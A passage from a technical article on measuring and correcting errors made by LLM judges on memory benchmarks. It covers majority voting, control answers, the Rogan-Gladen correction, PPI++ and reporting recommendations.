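The table allows a rough comparison between the majority and a single judge, which Uddin and colleagues don't make. When the judges split, two are right if the majority is right, and otherwise only one is. The average judge therefore agreed with the human labels on about 61% of split votes ((2 × 82.7% + 17.3%) / 3), compared with 82.7% for the majority. If a tenth of votes are split, voting raises overall agreement by about two percentage points over the average judge. The best of the three judges might have done as well alone.

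Voting can't correct mistakes that all the judges make. The human labels contradicted 4% of the unanimous yes votes and 8% of the unanimous no votes. Some of these contradictions may be human error, since the annotators disagreed with each other on 5% to 7% of decisions. Three judges given the same generous prompt and the same faulty gold answer will probably make the same mistake, and Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that judges may share biases.

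Split votes are a sensible place to start a human review, and TIDE's judges can also flag borderline cases for reviewers. But with one vote in ten split, a team that reviewed only the split votes would miss about three-quarters of the judges' disagreements with humans, because those would be in the unanimous votes.

### Showing the judge the dialogue

*Locomo-Plus* gives its judge the relevant messages, which can help with relative dates and faulty gold answers. There seems to be no published experiment that grades the same answers with and without these messages, so the size of the benefit is unknown. In TIDE, by contrast, Sobhani and colleagues never give their judges the source documents, which keeps the grading the same whether or not the answering model had them.

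The messages cited for a question may not be enough for a judge to check an answer, because they usually concern only the event in the gold answer. If the gold answer is the date of a camping trip in July and a system gives the date of one in August, the cited messages won't show whether the August trip happened. The full conversation would, but the judge would have to search it much as the memory system did.

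Giving the judge the dates of the question and the relevant messages would be an easy first step. It adds only a few words and would resolve many relative time expressions. But more context won't necessarily fix every error about time, as Zhang and colleagues found with their clinical judge.

### Control answers

Chanhnourack mixes control answers, whose correct marks are already known, into every judging run and sets a pass mark of 90%. The controls that the judge should accept exclude preference questions, because the rubrics for those questions would make no sense as replies.

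Controls would have exposed both of AutoMem's bugs, since the program would have rejected correct dates and accepted invented answers to adversarial questions. They are worse at detecting a judge that is somewhat too lenient. Suppose a judge accepts 17% of wrong answers and the controls include 12 wrong answers of typical difficulty. The judge will reject at least 11 of the 12, and so pass, 37% of the time. With easier controls, it will pass more often.

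Better controls would include the replies that judges are known to misgrade:

- a date that is one day off
- the correct date of a different event
- a list with one item missing
- a vague answer on the right topic
- a correct answer with a cautious remark

The deliberately wrong answers from penfieldlabs work this way, and 1,540 of them give a much more precise error rate than 12 would. Correct controls are just as necessary, because a change that fixes one kind of error can cause another. Chanhnourack tested a step that checked the memory system's draft answers, and rejected it because it fixed three wrong answers but broke 11 of 58 correct ones.

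### Correcting a score with human labels

Researchers can also leave the judge as it is and correct the score afterwards. They have people label a sample of answers, then calculate two rates: the share of correct answers that the judge accepts (t) and the share of wrong answers that it accepts (f). As explained earlier, these rates turn a true accuracy of h into an observed rate of

p = f + (t − f)h.

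Solving for h gives

h = (p − f) / (t − f).

In words, true accuracy is the observed rate minus the false-acceptance rate, divided by the true-acceptance rate minus the false-acceptance rate.

This estimator comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. It corrects estimates of how common a disease is when the diagnostic test makes mistakes, as *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* explains. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it the same way as above. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) apply it to LLM judges.

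In Shu and colleagues' sample, the judge accepted 17% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones. If it gives a system 60%, the corrected score is

(0.60 − 0.17) / (0.97 − 0.17) = 0.43 / 0.80 ≈ 0.54.

That estimate is imprecise because the sample contained so few wrong answers. Varying the 17% across its plausible range moves the corrected score from 40% to 58%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* therefore adds a confidence interval and a method for choosing how many right and wrong answers to label. For a judge like this one, labelling more wrong answers would improve precision most.

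According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction also becomes unstable when t and f are close together. If a judge accepts 97% of correct answers and 63% of wrong ones, the denominator is 0.34, so a one-point error in the observed score becomes an error of about three points in the corrected score. If the two rates are equal, the denominator is zero and the judge's score contains no information about accuracy.

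### When one system gives vaguer answers

The estimator needs the judge's error rates for the system under test. A team that labels one sample and reuses it for every system assumes that these rates are the same for all of them. That assumption fails when some systems give vaguer answers than others, because judges accept vague answers more often.

In this invented comparison, system C gives the same mix of answers as the labelled sample. Half of system D's wrong answers are vague. The judge accepts 63% of the vague ones and 11% of the others, the same rates as in the penfieldlabs test, so it accepts 37% of D's wrong answers.

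| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Correct answers accepted | 97% | 97% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 17% | 37% |
| Judge's score | 65% | 67% |
| Score corrected with f = 17% | 60% | 62.5% |

The correction works for C but overstates D's accuracy by 12.5 points, so D still ranks first even though it is the worse system. A larger labelled sample from systems like C would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the rate for those systems, which does not apply to D.

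Real error rates differ between systems, as Yu and colleagues' audit showed. The same problem arises in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the estimator to correct an LLM judge that looks for similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. Its labelled sample included no pairs of human reviews, so it assumes that the error rates carry over to those pairs, which it calls "plausible but untested".

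Correcting for grading errors separately in easy and hard cases can partly solve the problem. *From Alarms to Probabilities* does this for people who review alarms from industrial machinery, with an assumed false-positive rate of 5% to 10% for clear cases and 15% to 30% for a group with many hard ones. Designers of a memory test could estimate separate rates for dates, lists and other answers. That still wouldn't be enough if one system gave vaguer answers than another within the same category.

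A better remedy is to label a random sample of each system's own answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* considers a method of this kind called PPI++, which can take the form

corrected score = H + λ(J − J_s).

H is the share of the sample that people accept, J_s is the share of the same sample that the judge accepts, and J is the share of all the system's answers that the judge accepts. The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge, and researchers choose it to make the estimate as precise as possible.

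Suppose people accept 51 of 100 sampled answers from system D, while the judge accepts 68 of the same 100 and 67% of all D's answers. With λ = 1, the corrected score is 51 + (67 − 68) = 50%, which is right. This method takes more work because each system needs its own labelled sample, but it doesn't assume that the judge makes the same errors on every system.

Neither correction shows which individual marks are wrong, so a developer can't use either one to find out why a system failed. If the human graders follow a faulty answer key, the corrected score will also contain the key's errors.

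### What to report

A paper that uses an LLM judge on these tests should include:

- the exact judge model, its full instructions and the code for any rules that run before it
- the version of the answer key and any corrections to it
- the counts of false acceptances and false rejections for each system, from a random sample that people graded without seeing the judge's marks
- the standard those people used, including whether they followed the gold answer or the conversation
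- results on difficult control answers, both correct and wrong, by type of error
- separate shares of fully correct, partly correct and wrong answers
- the judge's original score beside any corrected score, with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the human sample
- every question, reply and mark, so that others can grade the answers again
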